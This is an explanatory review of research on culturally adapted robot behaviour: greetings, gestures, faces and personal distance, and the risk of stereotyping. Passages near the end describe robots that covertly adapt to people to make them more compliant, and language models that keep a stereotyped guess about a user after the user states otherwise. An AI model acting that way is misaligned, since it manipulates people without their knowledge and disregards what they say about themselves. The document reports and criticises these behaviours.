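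The raters were also judging customs other than their own. To prepare them, Gjaci and colleagues showed them two short TED excerpts for each culture, and some may have known little else about how Turks or Italians gesture. In the Japanese ratings, the full system scored 6.45 for cultural match, while real Japanese speakers scored 6.28. Twenty people are too few to make much of that gap, but the raters may have been judging by a stereotype of how Japanese people gesture.

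Even a perfect system of this kind would have learned only how people move when they give TED talks. These are polished speeches to a large audience, and Gjaci and colleagues kept only videos in which the speaker was standing with empty hands. An Italian who spreads her arms on stage may keep them by her sides when she tells a hotel guest where breakfast is. A robot trained on the talks could address a single guest as if from a stage, and it would not have learned how to move while listening.

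### Correcting the guess

A robot can correct a wrong first guess by learning from people's responses. ARMAR-IIIb, which started with Japanese greeting rules, learned from questionnaires over 30 meetings with 18 Germans. After each meeting, the participant rated the greeting from 1 to 5. Anyone who gave a 3 or less also said which greeting would have been better and when, if ever, the robot's choice would have been right. The program then raised or lowered the weights for that greeting in those circumstances. The adjustments became smaller over the experiment, so the first few participants had more influence than the last few.

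By the end, after no more meetings than a visitor might have in a week, the robot offered its hand more often and bowed less, although it still bowed in some situations. It had also stopped using the workplace greeting "otsukaresama desu", which the researchers had translated literally into German as thanks for the other person's effort. The robot's greetings also came to include hugs, because some participants said a hug would be appropriate. Trovato and colleagues compared sets of rules by adding up the squared differences between their weights. By this measure, the final rules were closer to a set based on German studies (0.324) than to the Japanese rules the robot started with (0.636).

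People may give a custom a low rating because the robot performs it badly. ARMAR-IIIb can't bend forward, so it could only approximate a bow, and some of the Germans may have disliked the movement rather than the idea of bowing.

Outside a laboratory, few people will fill in a questionnaire about a greeting, so a robot needs another way to tell whether its greeting was welcome. A smile may only be polite, and in a European school or office the law forbids using AI to infer emotions from it. Trovato and colleagues suggest more practical cues, including how far away the person stands, when they return the greeting and where they turn their head. These cues can also mislead. Someone who dislikes shaking hands may still take the hand a robot offers, and a robot that counts this as success will keep offering it. A step backward is much easier to interpret, and the robot can keep the new distance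 for the rest of the conversation without knowing anything about where the person comes from.

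## What happens when a robot matches its user's culture

A robot that guesses a person's culture correctly and moves as its makers intended may still be no clearer or more pleasant to deal with than one that treats everyone alike. Lim and colleagues' review of 50 studies of culture and robots can't show whether matching helps, because many of those studies only ask people in different countries what they think of robots. To find out, researchers have to change the robot's behavior and see how people respond.

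A good test of cultural matching needs people from two cultures and a version of the robot for each. Suppose Japanese guests prefer a robot that bows to one that offers its hand. They may prefer it because bowing is their custom, or because this robot bows gracefully and shakes hands badly. If German guests prefer the handshake, a clumsy handshake can't fully explain the Japanese preference. Averaging each group's preference for its own version gives the effect of matching, because any general difference in quality between the versions cancels out.

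If people respond better to a matched robot than to a mismatched one, even this design can't show whether the match pleased them or the mismatch put them off. A manufacturer deciding whether to adapt its robots to each culture or keep one standard needs to compare the matched robot with a neutral one, and few of the experiments described here did so.

### Understanding a robot's face

Many robots and animated characters have a standard set of expressions taken from basic emotion theory. In 2019, Chen and others in the Glasgow group replaced a robot's standard set with expressions modeled on what viewers from a particular culture expect. East Asian users then recognized its emotions significantly more often, according to Gosetti and Jack, who report no such gain for Western users. The standard set probably suited Western users fairly well already. In this and a related study, both East Asian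 and Western participants found the new expressions more human-like than the standard ones.

Gosetti and Jack belong to the group that developed the method, and they don't say how large either improvement was. The comparison also changed both the culture the expressions came from and how they were made, since the new ones were based on viewers' responses instead of a theory. Western participants found the new expressions more human-like too, so part of the improvement may be due to the better method. The researchers could check this by showing the East Asian expressions to Western viewers and the Western ones to East Asian viewers.

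Animated characters provide some evidence that culture matters as well. *Culture-related differences in aspects of behavior for virtual characters* (Endrass, Rehm and colleagues, 2011) cites an experiment by Koda and colleagues with comic-style characters designed for particular cultures. People interpreted the characters' emotions more accurately when the design came from their own culture.

Bennett's *The effects of culture and context on perceptions of robotic facial expressions*, however, reports two experiments with a total of 93 people in which East Asian and Western participants did not differ significantly in how well they recognized a robot's expressions, except for fear. The results also gave only partial support to the common idea that East Asians read emotion mainly from the eyes and Westerners mainly from the mouth. Westerners were better than East Asians at judging emotion from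 the robot's mouth alone, but East Asians had no advantage with the eyes and brows alone.

Context could override these cultural differences, most notably for fear. Bennett therefore suggested that robots with the right context might not need a different face for each culture. A modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 93, so the result doesn't show that the two groups were equally good. But it fits the research on human faces, where people read expressions from their own culture only slightly better, if at all. A robot in a hotel or clinic nearly always has a context, because it's talking about something and people can see what has just happened. So experiments that show a face by itself probably overstate how much a matched face would help in practice.

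### Greetings in Egypt and Japan

Trovato, Zecca and colleagues tested robot greetings on 61 people in Egypt and Japan in *Cross-cultural study on human-robot greeting interaction* (2013), two years before they published the greeting system for ARMAR-IIIb. Each participant joined what seemed to be a live video call to a laboratory in Tokyo, but the researchers were playing recordings of a single humanoid, KOBIAN, in two color schemes so that it looked like two robots.

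The Japanese version bowed, said "Konnichi wa" and introduced itself in English with a Japanese accent. The Arabic version raised a hand, gave an Arabic greeting and spoke English with an Arabic accent. It said goodbye with a hand on its heart and a nod. Participants saw both versions in random order.

The 18 Japanese participants with no ties to the Middle East preferred the Japanese version, and the 18 Egyptians with no ties to Japan preferred the Arabic one. On a five-point scale of cultural closeness, the Japanese rated their own version 0.61 points higher and the Egyptians rated theirs 0.51 points higher, an average of 0.56. But the scale included ratings from "foreign" to "native", so a Japanese person could rate the bowing robot as more native without enjoying its company more.

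People also answered the matched robot more often. The Egyptians replied to 26% of the Arabic version's greetings and 13% of the Japanese version's, while the Japanese replied to 21% of the Japanese version's and 4% of the Arabic version's. Both groups answered the human students who introduced the robots far more often. The Japanese replied to 75% of the Japanese student's greetings, and the Egyptians to 61% of the Arabic-speaking student's. Some participants said they hadn't thought the robot would listen, and a more familiar gesture is unlikely to change that.

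One of the examiners watched for signs of discomfort such as frowning or tightened eyelids. The Egyptians showed an average of 0.83 such signs with the Japanese version and 0.06 with the Arabic one. The Japanese showed an average of 0.33 with the Japanese version and 0.78 with the Arabic one. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the examiner also operated the video and so knew which robot each person was watching. People also frown when they can't follow what someone is saying, which is likely with an unfamiliar accent. In the questionnaires, neither version significantly changed how safe people felt.

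Another 25 participants had lived in the other country, spoke its language or took an interest in its culture. Their preferences mostly fell between those of the other two groups. The Japanese participants among them rated the two versions almost equally close to their own culture. A robot that chose its greeting by nationality would have bowed to them, though they cared little about the bow. Familiarity with a custom seems to matter more than nationality, although people who learn Arabic or move to Cairo may have liked the Arabic version because they were already enthusiastic about the culture.

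### Separating the body from the voice

The two versions of KOBIAN differed in gesture, greeting words and accent, so Trovato and colleagues asked participants to rate each one separately. The table shows the differences in ratings on a five-point scale for participants with no ties to the other culture, and the last column averages the two groups.

| What participants rated | Japanese preference for the Japanese version | Egyptian preference for the Arabic version | Average effect of matching |
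|---|---|---|---|
| Greeting gesture | 0.56 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Greeting words | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Spoken English | 0.11 | 1.39 | 0.75 |

Gesture had the smallest effect. For the Egyptians, the robot's English mattered about eight times as much as its gesture. Clarity probably explains part of this difference, because even the Japanese participants with ties to the Middle East preferred the Arabic version's English, by 0.42 points. The gesture ratings may also be too high, since someone who likes a robot's voice may rate its gesture more highly. Trovato and colleagues give no significance tests for these separate ratings.

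When participants explained their overall preference, 42% of their reasons concerned language or how easy the robot was to understand. Trovato and colleagues took the other 58% as a sign that more than language was involved. But some of those reasons were that the robot felt familiar, and being greeted in one's own language also makes a robot feel familiar. The researchers proposed a better experiment in which both robots would speak a language foreign to the participants and differ only in body language.

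Endrass and colleagues had already tried something similar with animated characters, who met in a virtual beer garden and spoke gibberish so that nobody could prefer one conversation for its content. The participants were German or Japanese, and the characters they saw looked like people from their own country. In each pair of half-minute clips, the characters behaved in a way typical of Germany in one clip and of Japan in the other.

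The researchers had taken these behaviors from video recordings of people in both countries meeting a stranger. Germans gestured faster and more widely. They often folded their arms or put their hands in their pockets, while Japanese people often joined their hands in front of the body and held each posture longer. The Japanese conversations also had more pauses and more moments when both people spoke at once.

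Fifteen Germans and 17 Japanese took part, all but one of them students. The published statistics imply that 13 of the 15 Germans preferred the German gesture width and that 13 preferred the German amount of overlapping speech. Eleven preferred the German postures, which was not quite a significant majority. Thirteen of the 17 Japanese participants preferred the Japanese postures, but the group had no significant preference about gesture width. Gesture speed made no significant difference in either country.

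These results are better evidence about body language than the video calls, but each country's participants made six comparisons, which raises the chance of a fluke. After a standard correction for this, the two German results would still be statistically significant, but the Japanese result for posture would not. The Japanese result may also reflect manners more than nationality, because hands in pockets can look rude when meeting a stranger.

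The Japanese participants tended to prefer the German clips for pauses and overlapping speech, but the difference was not statistically significant. Endrass and colleagues suggested afterwards that in Japanese the content of a conversation determines whether a pause is acceptable, so the pauses seemed out of place in gibberish. That is plausible, but people may also not enjoy watching everything they do themselves. A system that learns gestures from recordings, like the one trained on TED talks, copies what is common in a country, which may not be what its users like.

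Matching the voice alone doesn't always work either. The Next Web (2024) reported on a German study that compared a robot speaking standard German with one speaking the Berlin dialect. Overall, people rated the two about equally for trust and competence, but those who considered themselves proficient in the dialect favored the robot that spoke it. Kühne, one of the researchers, attributed their trust to people's tendency to like those who resemble them. The relevant similarity was in how each person talked, so using one speech setting for all of Germany, or even all of Berlin, would miss it.

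### Distance on screen and in the room

Experiments on distance have tended to use either few people or no physical robot. Lim and colleagues list two studies by Eresha and colleagues that examined how far away people wanted the robot Nao to be, both when it stood still and when it moved. Each study had 12 German and 12 Arab participants. With groups this small, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the typical variation between individuals. If people in one country typically differ by 30 cm, the two countries' averages would have to differ by about 36 cm. That is more than half the gap between Argentina and Romania, the extremes of the 42-country survey, so a study this small could miss a difference that matters to a designer.

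Joosse and colleagues recruited more people (86 Americans, 66 Argentines and 29 Chinese) and asked them whether a robot's approach was appropriate, but the participants judged videos of a virtual robot. Watching a robot come too close to someone on a screen is different from having to step back from one, so the answers reflect people's ideas of good manners more than their comfort. The samples also differed in age, with the Americans averaging 43 and the Chinese 30.

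Researchers often use video to reach people in several countries without shipping a robot. Sanoubari and Young (2018), in *Explicit, Neutral, or Implicit*, recruited Indian and American participants online to judge three humanoid robots after only briefly watching them talk to one another. Such methods can capture a first impression, but they can't show whether a foreign manner still bothers people after a week, or whether a familiar one still pleases them.

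### Two weeks in a care home

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) describes a longer test in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. The researchers offered residents a Pepper robot for six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks. The robot could talk, play music and games, show videos and call relatives. Thirty-three residents, with an average age of 82, completed the trial. Fifteen identified with English culture, 15 with Indian culture and only three with Japanese culture.

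The researchers assigned residents at random to a culturally matched robot, a generic robot or no robot. The matched robot knew the resident's cultural background from the start. With an English resident, it might wave and then bring up football or the Second World War. The generic robot had to guess, so it might bow to the same resident and ask about sumo wrestling. In the second week, both robots adapted to what each person had told them. The matched robot also generalised from the answers, so if an English resident said she liked sumo, it would guess that she might enjoy other parts of Japanese culture.

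The table shows average scores before and after the two weeks. Loneliness is scored from 8 to 32, where lower is better, and the other measures are scored from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Measure | Matched robot (12 people) | Generic robot (11 people) | No robot (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional wellbeing | 83.0 → 89.3 | 74.2 → 74.9 | 82.8 → 67.6 |
| Mental health overall | 77.6 → 78.4 | 73.5 → 68.0 | 76.2 → 63.3 |
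| Social functioning | 83.3 → 74.0 | 77.3 → 79.6 | 86.3 → 76.3 |
| Physical health overall | 57.2 → 53.9 | 59.1 → 55.1 | 61.7 → 62.6 |
| Loneliness | 14.9 → 14.3 | 18.8 → 17.2 | 15.7 → 16.5 |

The matched robot did significantly better than no robot for emotional wellbeing (p = 0.019), as did the two robot groups combined (p = 0.031). Most of the gap arose because scores fell by 15 points among residents without a robot, while they rose by 6 among those with the matched robot. The spread of scores in the group without a robot also more than doubled, which suggests that a few residents declined sharply. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that some residents in this group may have been disappointed to see their neighbors get a robot.

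The trial found no significant difference between the matched and generic robots, the only comparison that shows the effect of culture. The result for overall mental health came close to significance (p = 0.065 in the paper's text), but one of the paper's tables gives the same figure for the comparison with no robot. Loneliness did not improve significantly with either robot, and average loneliness fell more with the generic one. Physical health did not improve either. Social functioning fell about as much with the matched robot as with no robot, although this change was not significant.

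Residents rated the two robots about equally for cultural competence. At the end, they gave the culturally matched robot 22.4 out of 28 and the generic one 21.3, a difference that chance could easily produce in groups this small. By then both robots had spent a week adapting to the individual resident, which may have made the initial cultural matching less important. If so, a cultural profile is of little use in a robot that will live with someone for months.

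The University of Bedfordshire's press release *Culturally competent robots could improve mental health and loneliness in older people* announced a significant improvement in the mental health of residents who used the matched robot. These residents' own scores did not rise significantly, but they did significantly better than residents who had no robot, though only on emotional wellbeing. The release also reported a small positive effect on loneliness, which was not statistically significant.

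The trial provides even less evidence about nonverbal behavior. Apart from the greeting gesture, the two robots differed mainly in what they talked about and suggested. Neither followed residents around the room, and residents in both groups could decide how close their robot stood. A robot maker could reasonably cite the trial as cautious support for giving residents a robot, but not for adapting its movements to English or Indian culture.

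### Following a robot's advice

Manufacturers may also want a robot to match its user's culture because people are then more likely to do what it suggests. *When in Rome* (Wang, Rau and colleagues, 2010) reports an experiment in which a robot gave Chinese and American participants recommendations either explicitly (for example, "choose the second one") or implicitly (for example, by saying that the second one has some advantages). People changed their decisions more often when the robot used the style that was normal in their culture, which for the Chinese participants was the implicit one. The Chinese participants also had more negative attitudes to robots and relied less on the advice overall than the Americans.

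In *A Machiavellian robot in the wild* (Sanoubari, 2018), a robot in a public place asked for help from passersby who had not signed up for an experiment. They helped for significantly longer when the robot adapted to their culture than when its behavior didn't match. This is unusually good evidence in one respect, because the study measured what people did rather than what they wrote in a questionnaire. But the comparison was with a mismatched robot, so some people may have left early because the mismatch put them off.

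Both results may have more to do with language than with body language. Wang and colleagues varied how the robot phrased its advice, and Sanoubari built on their finding that culturally appropriate language improves how people see a robot. Andrist, Ziadee and colleagues also varied the robot's speech in *Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* (2015), which studied what makes a robot credible in English and Arabic. These experiments do not show whether a familiar bow or smile would persuade people in the same way.

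Greater compliance can help patients in health care. Gosetti and Jack point out that patients who misread the expressions of a caregiver from another culture may be less likely to follow treatment recommendations. If a resident ignores a robot's reminder to drink water because its manner seems cold, a more familiar manner could keep her out of hospital.

The same manner would also make a robot more persuasive when it is mistaken or trying to sell her something. A familiar greeting is no evidence that the advice is good, and the listener may not realize that it is influencing her. Sanoubari called the technique ethically questionable because a robot can adapt to people without their knowledge. The passersby gave up only a few minutes of their time, but a robot in a bank or a pharmacy could ask for much more.

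People might correct for this by trusting the robot less after it makes a mistake. Criminal Law Library Blog's *When Humanlike Robots Make Mistakes* describes a 2026 experiment by Yigit Topoglu and colleagues on robots that were more or less socially expressive. When an expressive robot made an error, people could react to it more as a social violation than as a technical failure. The experiment did not vary culture, but a robot with familiar manners might lose trust in the same way. The lost trust would protect people only from later bad advice, and only if they noticed the first mistake.

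To find out whether matching helps people, researchers would have to vary whether the robot's advice is good, as well as count how often people follow it. Suppose people accept 60% of the good advice and 20% of the bad advice from a neutral robot, and 80% and 40% from a matched one. The matched robot has made them more compliant but no better at telling good advice from bad. If 90 of every 100 recommendations are good, people will accept 18 more good ones and 2 more bad ones from the matched robot. They benefit overall only if a bad recommendation does less than nine times as much harm as a good one does good.

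That trade-off may be acceptable when a robot recommends films, but not when it recommends a dose of medicine. When giving medical or financial advice, a robot could still greet people in a familiar way, then show its recommendation and reasons on a screen and offer to fetch a nurse or an adviser.

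## How localization turns into stereotyping

In most experiments on cultural matching, the researchers chose the participants and knew, or thought they knew, which culture each one belonged to. A robot in a hotel lobby has only general information about groups to apply to whoever walks in. Researchers measure how a group behaves on average, and a designer treats that average as typical of a country. The robot then assigns a guest to that country and imitates the average behavior when it interacts with her. For example, a finding that most of 60 students tested in Osaka preferred a bow would become an assumption that a guest wants a bow because the robot has classified her as Japanese.

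### From an average to a person

The average itself may be wrong, because many samples are small or lopsided, like the Romanian one in the survey of personal distance. There is even less research on trust. Cirasa and Conti (2025) searched for studies of how culture affects trust in robots and found 104 articles, but only seven met their criteria, and none of those involved direct interaction with a physical robot.

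Treating a country's average as a measure of its culture adds another error, because the average may reflect something else. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri point out in *Culture Is Not What You Think It Is* that comparing nationalities can't separate culture from politics and economics. If people in one country keep away from robots because robots have just replaced workers at a factory there, a survey would record this as a cultural preference for distance.

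Grouping countries by culture doesn't solve the problem. Korn, Akalin and Gouveia's *Understanding Cultural Preferences for Social Robots* surveyed 794 people in Germany, Egypt, Jordan and Saudi Arabia and found that preferences differed even where cultural backgrounds were similar. The Egyptians' answers were closer to the Germans' than to those from the other two Arab countries.

People within a country also differ. In a 2023 study in Thailand, Franco and Roach found that Thais of Chinese ancestry and other Thais differed in how receptive they were to humanoid robots. When a designer averages two such groups, the smaller one gets the worse fit. Suppose 85% of a country's people want a robot to stop 100 cm away and the other 15% want 140 cm. The national average is 106 cm, which is 6 cm off for the majority and 34 cm off for the minority.

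Migration makes it even harder to infer what a person is like from their country. In 2014, Torta and colleagues tested a small care robot with older people in Austria and Israel and found no significant cultural differences. Many of the Israelis had Austrian or German ancestry, so the two groups may have had more in common than one would expect from their nationalities.

One cultural profile can't fit everyone in a mixed household. If a grandmother grew up in Osaka, her son-in-law in São Paulo and the children in London, a home robot set to "Japanese" suits the grandmother at most. The makers could let it adapt to one family member, but people may disagree about which one. Mussakhojayeva and Sandygulova studied whether a robot in a public place should adapt to the child or the adult in front of it, and found differences between people from Kazakhstan and the United States.

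Some people have no nationality for a robot to look up. Myanmar, for example, denies citizenship to most Rohingya. Others may have a passport from a state they fled, and a Kurdish refugee from Turkey might not welcome a greeting in Turkish. Ornelas and colleagues warn that a definition of culture that leaves such people out will produce robots for an already privileged few. The badge-reading conference robot would give a stateless visitor a harmless nod, but she might notice that it greeted everyone else more warmly.

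### Two tests of the nationality proxy

If nationality is a good stand-in for culture, it should predict how people treat a robot about as well as their own values do. *Cultural Values, but not Nationality, Predict Social Inclusion of Robots* (Marchesi, Roselli and Wykowska, 2021) compared nationality and values as predictors, using an online ball game. The final sample was 57 English and 58 Chinese adults. They first answered a questionnaire about their values, which gave each person a score for collectivism. Then they played catch on a screen with a man called Davide and the humanoid robot iCub. Each time they caught the ball, they had half a second to choose which of the two to throw it to.

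People with higher collectivism scores threw to the robot more often, and this effect did not differ significantly between the English and the Chinese. Each extra point raised the odds of a throw to the robot by about 16%, which would take someone from throwing to it half the time to about 54% of the time.

The paper's title overstates its results. Marchesi and colleagues report no figure for the effect of nationality itself on the throws, and nationality did matter elsewhere in the experiment. When asked to show how close the man and the robot were, Chinese participants chose pictures with the two farther apart than English participants did. Among Chinese participants, but not English ones, those who attributed more intentions to robots threw to iCub less often.

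The data also have problems. The researchers discarded 43% of the throws because participants had pressed the key within a tenth of a second of the signal, too quickly to be reacting to it. They don't report adjusting for the similarity among each person's throws, and without that adjustment the result would look more certain than it is. All the Chinese participants spoke fluent English, so they may not have been typical.

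Even so, the experiment suggests that people of the same nationality differ in their values, and that these differences affect how they treat a robot. A robot set up by country can't adjust for these differences. Setting it up by each person's values is hardly practical, however, because few people will answer 26 questions before a robot greets them. The participants also saw iCub only as a player on a screen, so the result doesn't show which people would want it to bow.

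In 2018 Birgit Lugrin and colleagues tested a robot that talked with German and Japanese participants in either an individualist or a collectivist style. The Japanese participants showed no discomfort with the individualist robot, although by the usual classification of the two countries they should have preferred the collectivist one. These Japanese participants were recruited at a university in Germany and were used to German ways.

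We would expect this if living abroad changes people's preferences. But the Germans did not significantly prefer either style, though on average they leaned toward the individualist one. The two styles may have been too similar for anyone to mind the difference, in which case students who had never left Japan would have been just as comfortable.

In the greeting experiment in Egypt and Japan, ties to the other culture tended to weaken people's preferences, so nationality probably becomes a worse guide as people spend more time among other customs. That makes it least reliable in airports, universities and international conferences, where robots meet the widest mix of nationalities and their makers have the most reason to rely on nationality.

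### When a guess is worth making

A robot can guess wrong now and then and still do more good than harm. Suppose that a correct local gesture is better than a neutral one by an amount b, and that a wrong one is worse than neutral by an amount c. If the robot guesses correctly with probability p, the average gain from localizing is

p × b − (1 − p) × c

This is positive only if

p > c / (b + c)

If a wrong gesture does three times as much harm as a correct one does good (b = 1, c = 3), the robot has to be right more than 75% of the time for adapting to do more good than harm. The threshold is 50% if the harm and benefit are equal, and 90% if the harm is nine times as great.

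Recognizing someone's nationality is only part of guessing correctly. Suppose the robot gets the nationality right 95% of the time. Of the people it identifies correctly, 85% follow the national custom among themselves, and 90% of those would welcome it from a robot. The robot then performs the gesture recognizably nine times out of ten. Its chance of success is

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65

Each figure looks respectable, but together they fall well short of 75%.

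Real values are hard to find because few experiments have included a neutral robot. In the experiment with animated characters in a beer garden, 13 of the 17 Japanese participants (76%) preferred Japanese postures to German ones. That is barely above the threshold, and with so few people the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 93%. Some of those 13 might have liked neutral postures just as well.

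The rule also uses only the average, as if errors fell on people at random. Suppose 85% of a country's people like the local gesture and 15% dislike it. With the same b and c, the average gain is 0.85 − 0.45 = 0.4 per greeting, so the rule favors localizing. But the errors fall on the same people every time. Over 200 greetings a year, someone in the majority gains 200 units and someone in the minority loses 600. The real harm could be greater, because by the twentieth wrong greeting the person in the minority may conclude that the makers never considered people like her. Designers should therefore calculate the result for the worst-served group as well as the average.

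Some people will also resent being categorized even when the guess is right. If this costs d on every greeting, the threshold rises to

p > (c + d) / (b + c)

With b = 1, c = 3 and d = 0.5, the robot has to be right more than 87.5% of the time for localizing to have a net benefit. If d is as large as b, localizing never has a net benefit, even if the robot is always right.

d probably depends on whether people can see that the robot has sorted them. A robot in an Osaka hotel that bows to every guest singles nobody out. The conference robot, however, bows to a Japanese engineer just after shaking hands with her German colleague. Even if she has bowed all her life, she may dislike this, because it shows that the robot treated her as Japanese first and as an engineer second. A single setting for a whole country is cruder than a guess about each person, but it is less offensive in this respect.

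### Parody

A robot's bow may seem mocking as well as patronizing. A stiff machine has to exaggerate a gesture to make it recognizable, and its designers will be drawn to the gestures that most clearly distinguish one culture from another. But a distinctive gesture can still be uncommon. If people in one country spread their arms wide in 10% of their sentences and people elsewhere do so in 5%, the gesture is a useful clue to where a speaker comes from. A robot that makes it in every sentence is still caricaturing the first group, who leave it out of 90% of theirs.

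In a 2018 experiment by Shidujaman and Mi, people from China, Thailand, Japan and Bangladesh watched the small humanoid robot Nao perform greetings. They often recognized their own country's greeting and rated it more positively than a generic one. People apparently liked seeing their own customs, which is some evidence against the worry about parody. But a caricature is also easy to recognize and may be amusing the first time. Raters may even reward a stereotype, as those who judged the gestures learned from TED talks may have done. Designers who choose whatever scores best on such ratings may gradually select for stereotypes.

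Religious gestures are riskier. Shahid and colleagues (2014) had Pakistani and Dutch children play a game with iCat, a cat-like robot. The Pakistani children often made a prayer gesture when they were unsure of an answer, and at least three of them thought it strange that iCat could not pray. A designer could easily add the gesture for Pakistan, and some of the children might be pleased, but their parents might be offended to see a toy pretend to pray.

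### Whether a robot should classify people at all

Some critics think robots shouldn't guess people's cultural background at all, even though larger samples and better cameras would make the guesses more accurate. Williams (2023) argues against letting robots represent, recognize or reason about identity characteristics such as age, gender, race and cultural background. Williams grants that researchers have good reasons for wanting robots to do this, but holds that ontological, perceptual and deployment concerns outweigh them. Roughly, these concerns are whether the categories are real and stable enough to store, whether a machine can detect them, and what happens once the machine is in use. Identity characteristics also vary with time and place. Someone most Americans would call Black may be considered mixed-race in Brazil, so a label that a robot stored in Chicago could be wrong in Salvador.

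Williams (2022) made the same case earlier, about race alone. Williams also considered the opposite danger of colorblindness, where refusing to notice race means ignoring the disadvantages that come with it, but judged the concerns about classification to be greater.

The case is strongest for race and much weaker for preferences people state themselves. A robot can remember that a visitor doesn't want to shake hands without storing anything about who she is. A total ban would also have drawbacks, as Williams recognizes in asking whether robots should even understand or generate descriptions of people. If a nurse tells a hospital robot to take a blanket to the old man by the window, the robot has to make some judgment about age.

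In *Towards Culturally Robust Robots* (2014), Selma Šabanović and colleagues criticized how roboticists treat culture. Their alternative, as Ornelas and colleagues explain, starts from the idea that culture, scientific practice and technology shape one another. On this view, a robot that performs a custom may also change it. If hotel robots all over Japan bow at 30 degrees, guests may get used to bowing back at the same angle, and the next survey will record this as Japanese custom.

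Ornelas and colleagues go further and describe culture as emerging from people's interactions, so a robot should learn it by taking part. They leave the method to future research. Such a robot would avoid fixed tables of national customs, but most of its encounters would be with the local majority, so it could still apply the majority's customs to everyone else.

### Culture as a first guess

Some roboticists who build culture-aware machines have a good reply to these criticisms. They distinguish a bias, which stays the same whatever a person does, from a first guess, which the robot drops when the evidence contradicts it. When a care robot has to suggest an activity to a stranger, one that is popular in her culture is slightly more likely to please her than one picked at random. They compare revising such a guess to a passage in Umberto Eco's novel *The Name of the Rose*, in which a distant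 shape is first seen as a body, then as an animal, then as a horse, and finally as a particular horse. People also start with first impressions of strangers, and most manage to revise them.

The argument depends on whether the first guess speeds up getting to know the individual, which supporters list as a question for future research. The care-home trial provides little evidence that it does, since residents ended up rating the matched and generic robots about equally for cultural competence.

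A first guess based on culture is most useful in the first few seconds, when the robot knows nothing else about the person. But the robot can't revise its guess until it has seen a response, so a visitor who meets it once gets the unrevised stereotype. Revising the guess can help only people who meet the robot again, and only if it remembers them.

Politeness can even push the robot's revision in the wrong direction. Suppose a robot estimates a 90% chance that a guest wants a bow. Guests who want one return it 90% of the time, and guests who don't want one return it 60% of the time out of courtesy. If the guest doesn't return the bow, the robot's estimate should fall to 69%. If she returns it, the estimate should rise to 93%. So a guest who doesn't want a bow will still raise the estimate 60% of the time. She may also not realize that the robot has made a guess she could correct.

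Telling the machine outright should work better, but may not always be enough. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) tested large language models, which now run many talking machines, on artificial conversations that contained stereotyped cues about the user. The models inferred the user's demographic group from these cues. For a number of groups, they kept that inference even after the user had explicitly identified with a different group. A robot that runs on such a model might keep treating a guest as Japanese after she says she is Brazilian.

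The researchers largely corrected this by adjusting the models' internal activity. They trained a linear probe, a simple program that detects from this activity which group the model has assigned to the user, and used it to steer the model toward the identity the user had stated. A robot maker that only rents access to a model usually can't make this correction, because it can't reach the model's internal activity. The test used only text. A robot that stores greeting preferences in a separate table could overwrite the entry.

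Revision can also replace one stereotype with another. The matched robot in the care-home trial, for example, could generalize from an English resident's liking for sumo to Japanese culture as a whole. A more cautious robot would change only what it had assumed about her interest in sumo and ask about the rest.

A robot can also use a guess about a guest's culture to prepare for the guest's greeting instead of greeting first. In Osaka, it can expect a bow, so that it recognizes and returns one quickly, but still shake hands with a guest who holds out her hand. While it waits, a small nod is enough. If the guess is wrong, the robot may respond a little more slowly, but it won't have greeted the guest with a gesture meant for someone else.

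## What a single standard gets wrong and what it protects

A robot that treats everyone alike doesn't have to guess anyone's culture, but someone still has to decide how it treats them. Makers who set its distance, smile and gestures without thinking about culture will tend to use what feels normal to them or what their textbooks recommend, much of which comes from a small part of the world.

In a lecture on humanoid robots, Hoffmann (2022) taught personal-space zones that originated with Edward Hall, noting that they describe northern Europeans and that distance depends on culture. A student who programmed a robot with these zones but ignored the caveats would make it keep northern European distances from everyone.

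Gosetti and Jack describe the same problem with faces. Most of what psychologists know about how people judge each other comes from participants in Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. Designers who build on this research often give a happy character a broad, intense smile. Findings about which faces look attractive, trustworthy or dominant often come from WEIRD participants judging young White men's faces, so the range of both participants and faces is narrow.

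A study of Americans alone can't show which of its findings will hold elsewhere, but that doesn't make them false. An expression that Americans read as joy may well look joyful in Ethiopia too, and the six-country study by Brooks and colleagues suggests that it does.

### Defaults taken from AI models

Robot makers may also let an AI model choose the robot's gestures. *Mind the Gesture* (Yerukola, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) tested how such models handle gestures that offend people in some countries. The researchers matched 25 gestures, including the thumbs-up and crossed fingers, with 85 countries, making 288 pairs. About five people rated each pair on a scale from not offensive to hateful and explained what the gesture meant. Crossed fingers, which Americans use to wish someone luck, can offend women in Vietnam.

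The raters came from the right region but not always the right country, so an Indonesian might have judged a gesture for Vietnam. The researchers also used a low threshold, counting a gesture as offensive if three raters found it at least rude or if a single rater called it hateful.

In one task, the models had to judge whether a gesture was offensive in a named country. Given a picture, GPT-4o flagged 87% of the offensive gestures but also 58% of the harmless ones. Image generators, by contrast, accepted most requests to draw an offensive gesture. DALL-E 3 refused only 10.7% of them, and Imagen 3 refused 47.7%.

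Another task described the purpose of a gesture without naming it, for example by asking for a picture of someone wishing another person luck in Vietnam. In countries where the American gesture is offensive, DALL-E 3 still drew it 84.1% of the time and Imagen 3 did so 60.5% of the time. GPT-4, which answered in text, suggested it in 36.2% of cases. GPT-4o was given a picture of the gesture and asked whether it suited the purpose, and it was wrong 82.8% of the time. That error rate is harder to interpret because the test covered only countries where the gesture is offensive, so the right answer was always no. A model that always answered yes would get every question wrong even if it had no bias toward American gestures.

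The researchers also compared how accurately models identified offensive gestures in the United States and elsewhere.

| Model | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 65% | 48.3% |
| DALL-E 3 | 27–41% | 8–16% |
| Imagen 3, for gestures offensive in only one of the two settings | 66–67% | 25–33% |

GPT-4o doesn't fit the pattern. For gestures that are harmless in the United States but offensive elsewhere, it was right about the United States 30% of the time and about the other countries 86.7% of the time. It calls most gestures offensive, so it looks well informed about countries where they are offensive. The comparison covers only 25 gestures, so a few of them could shift these percentages substantially.

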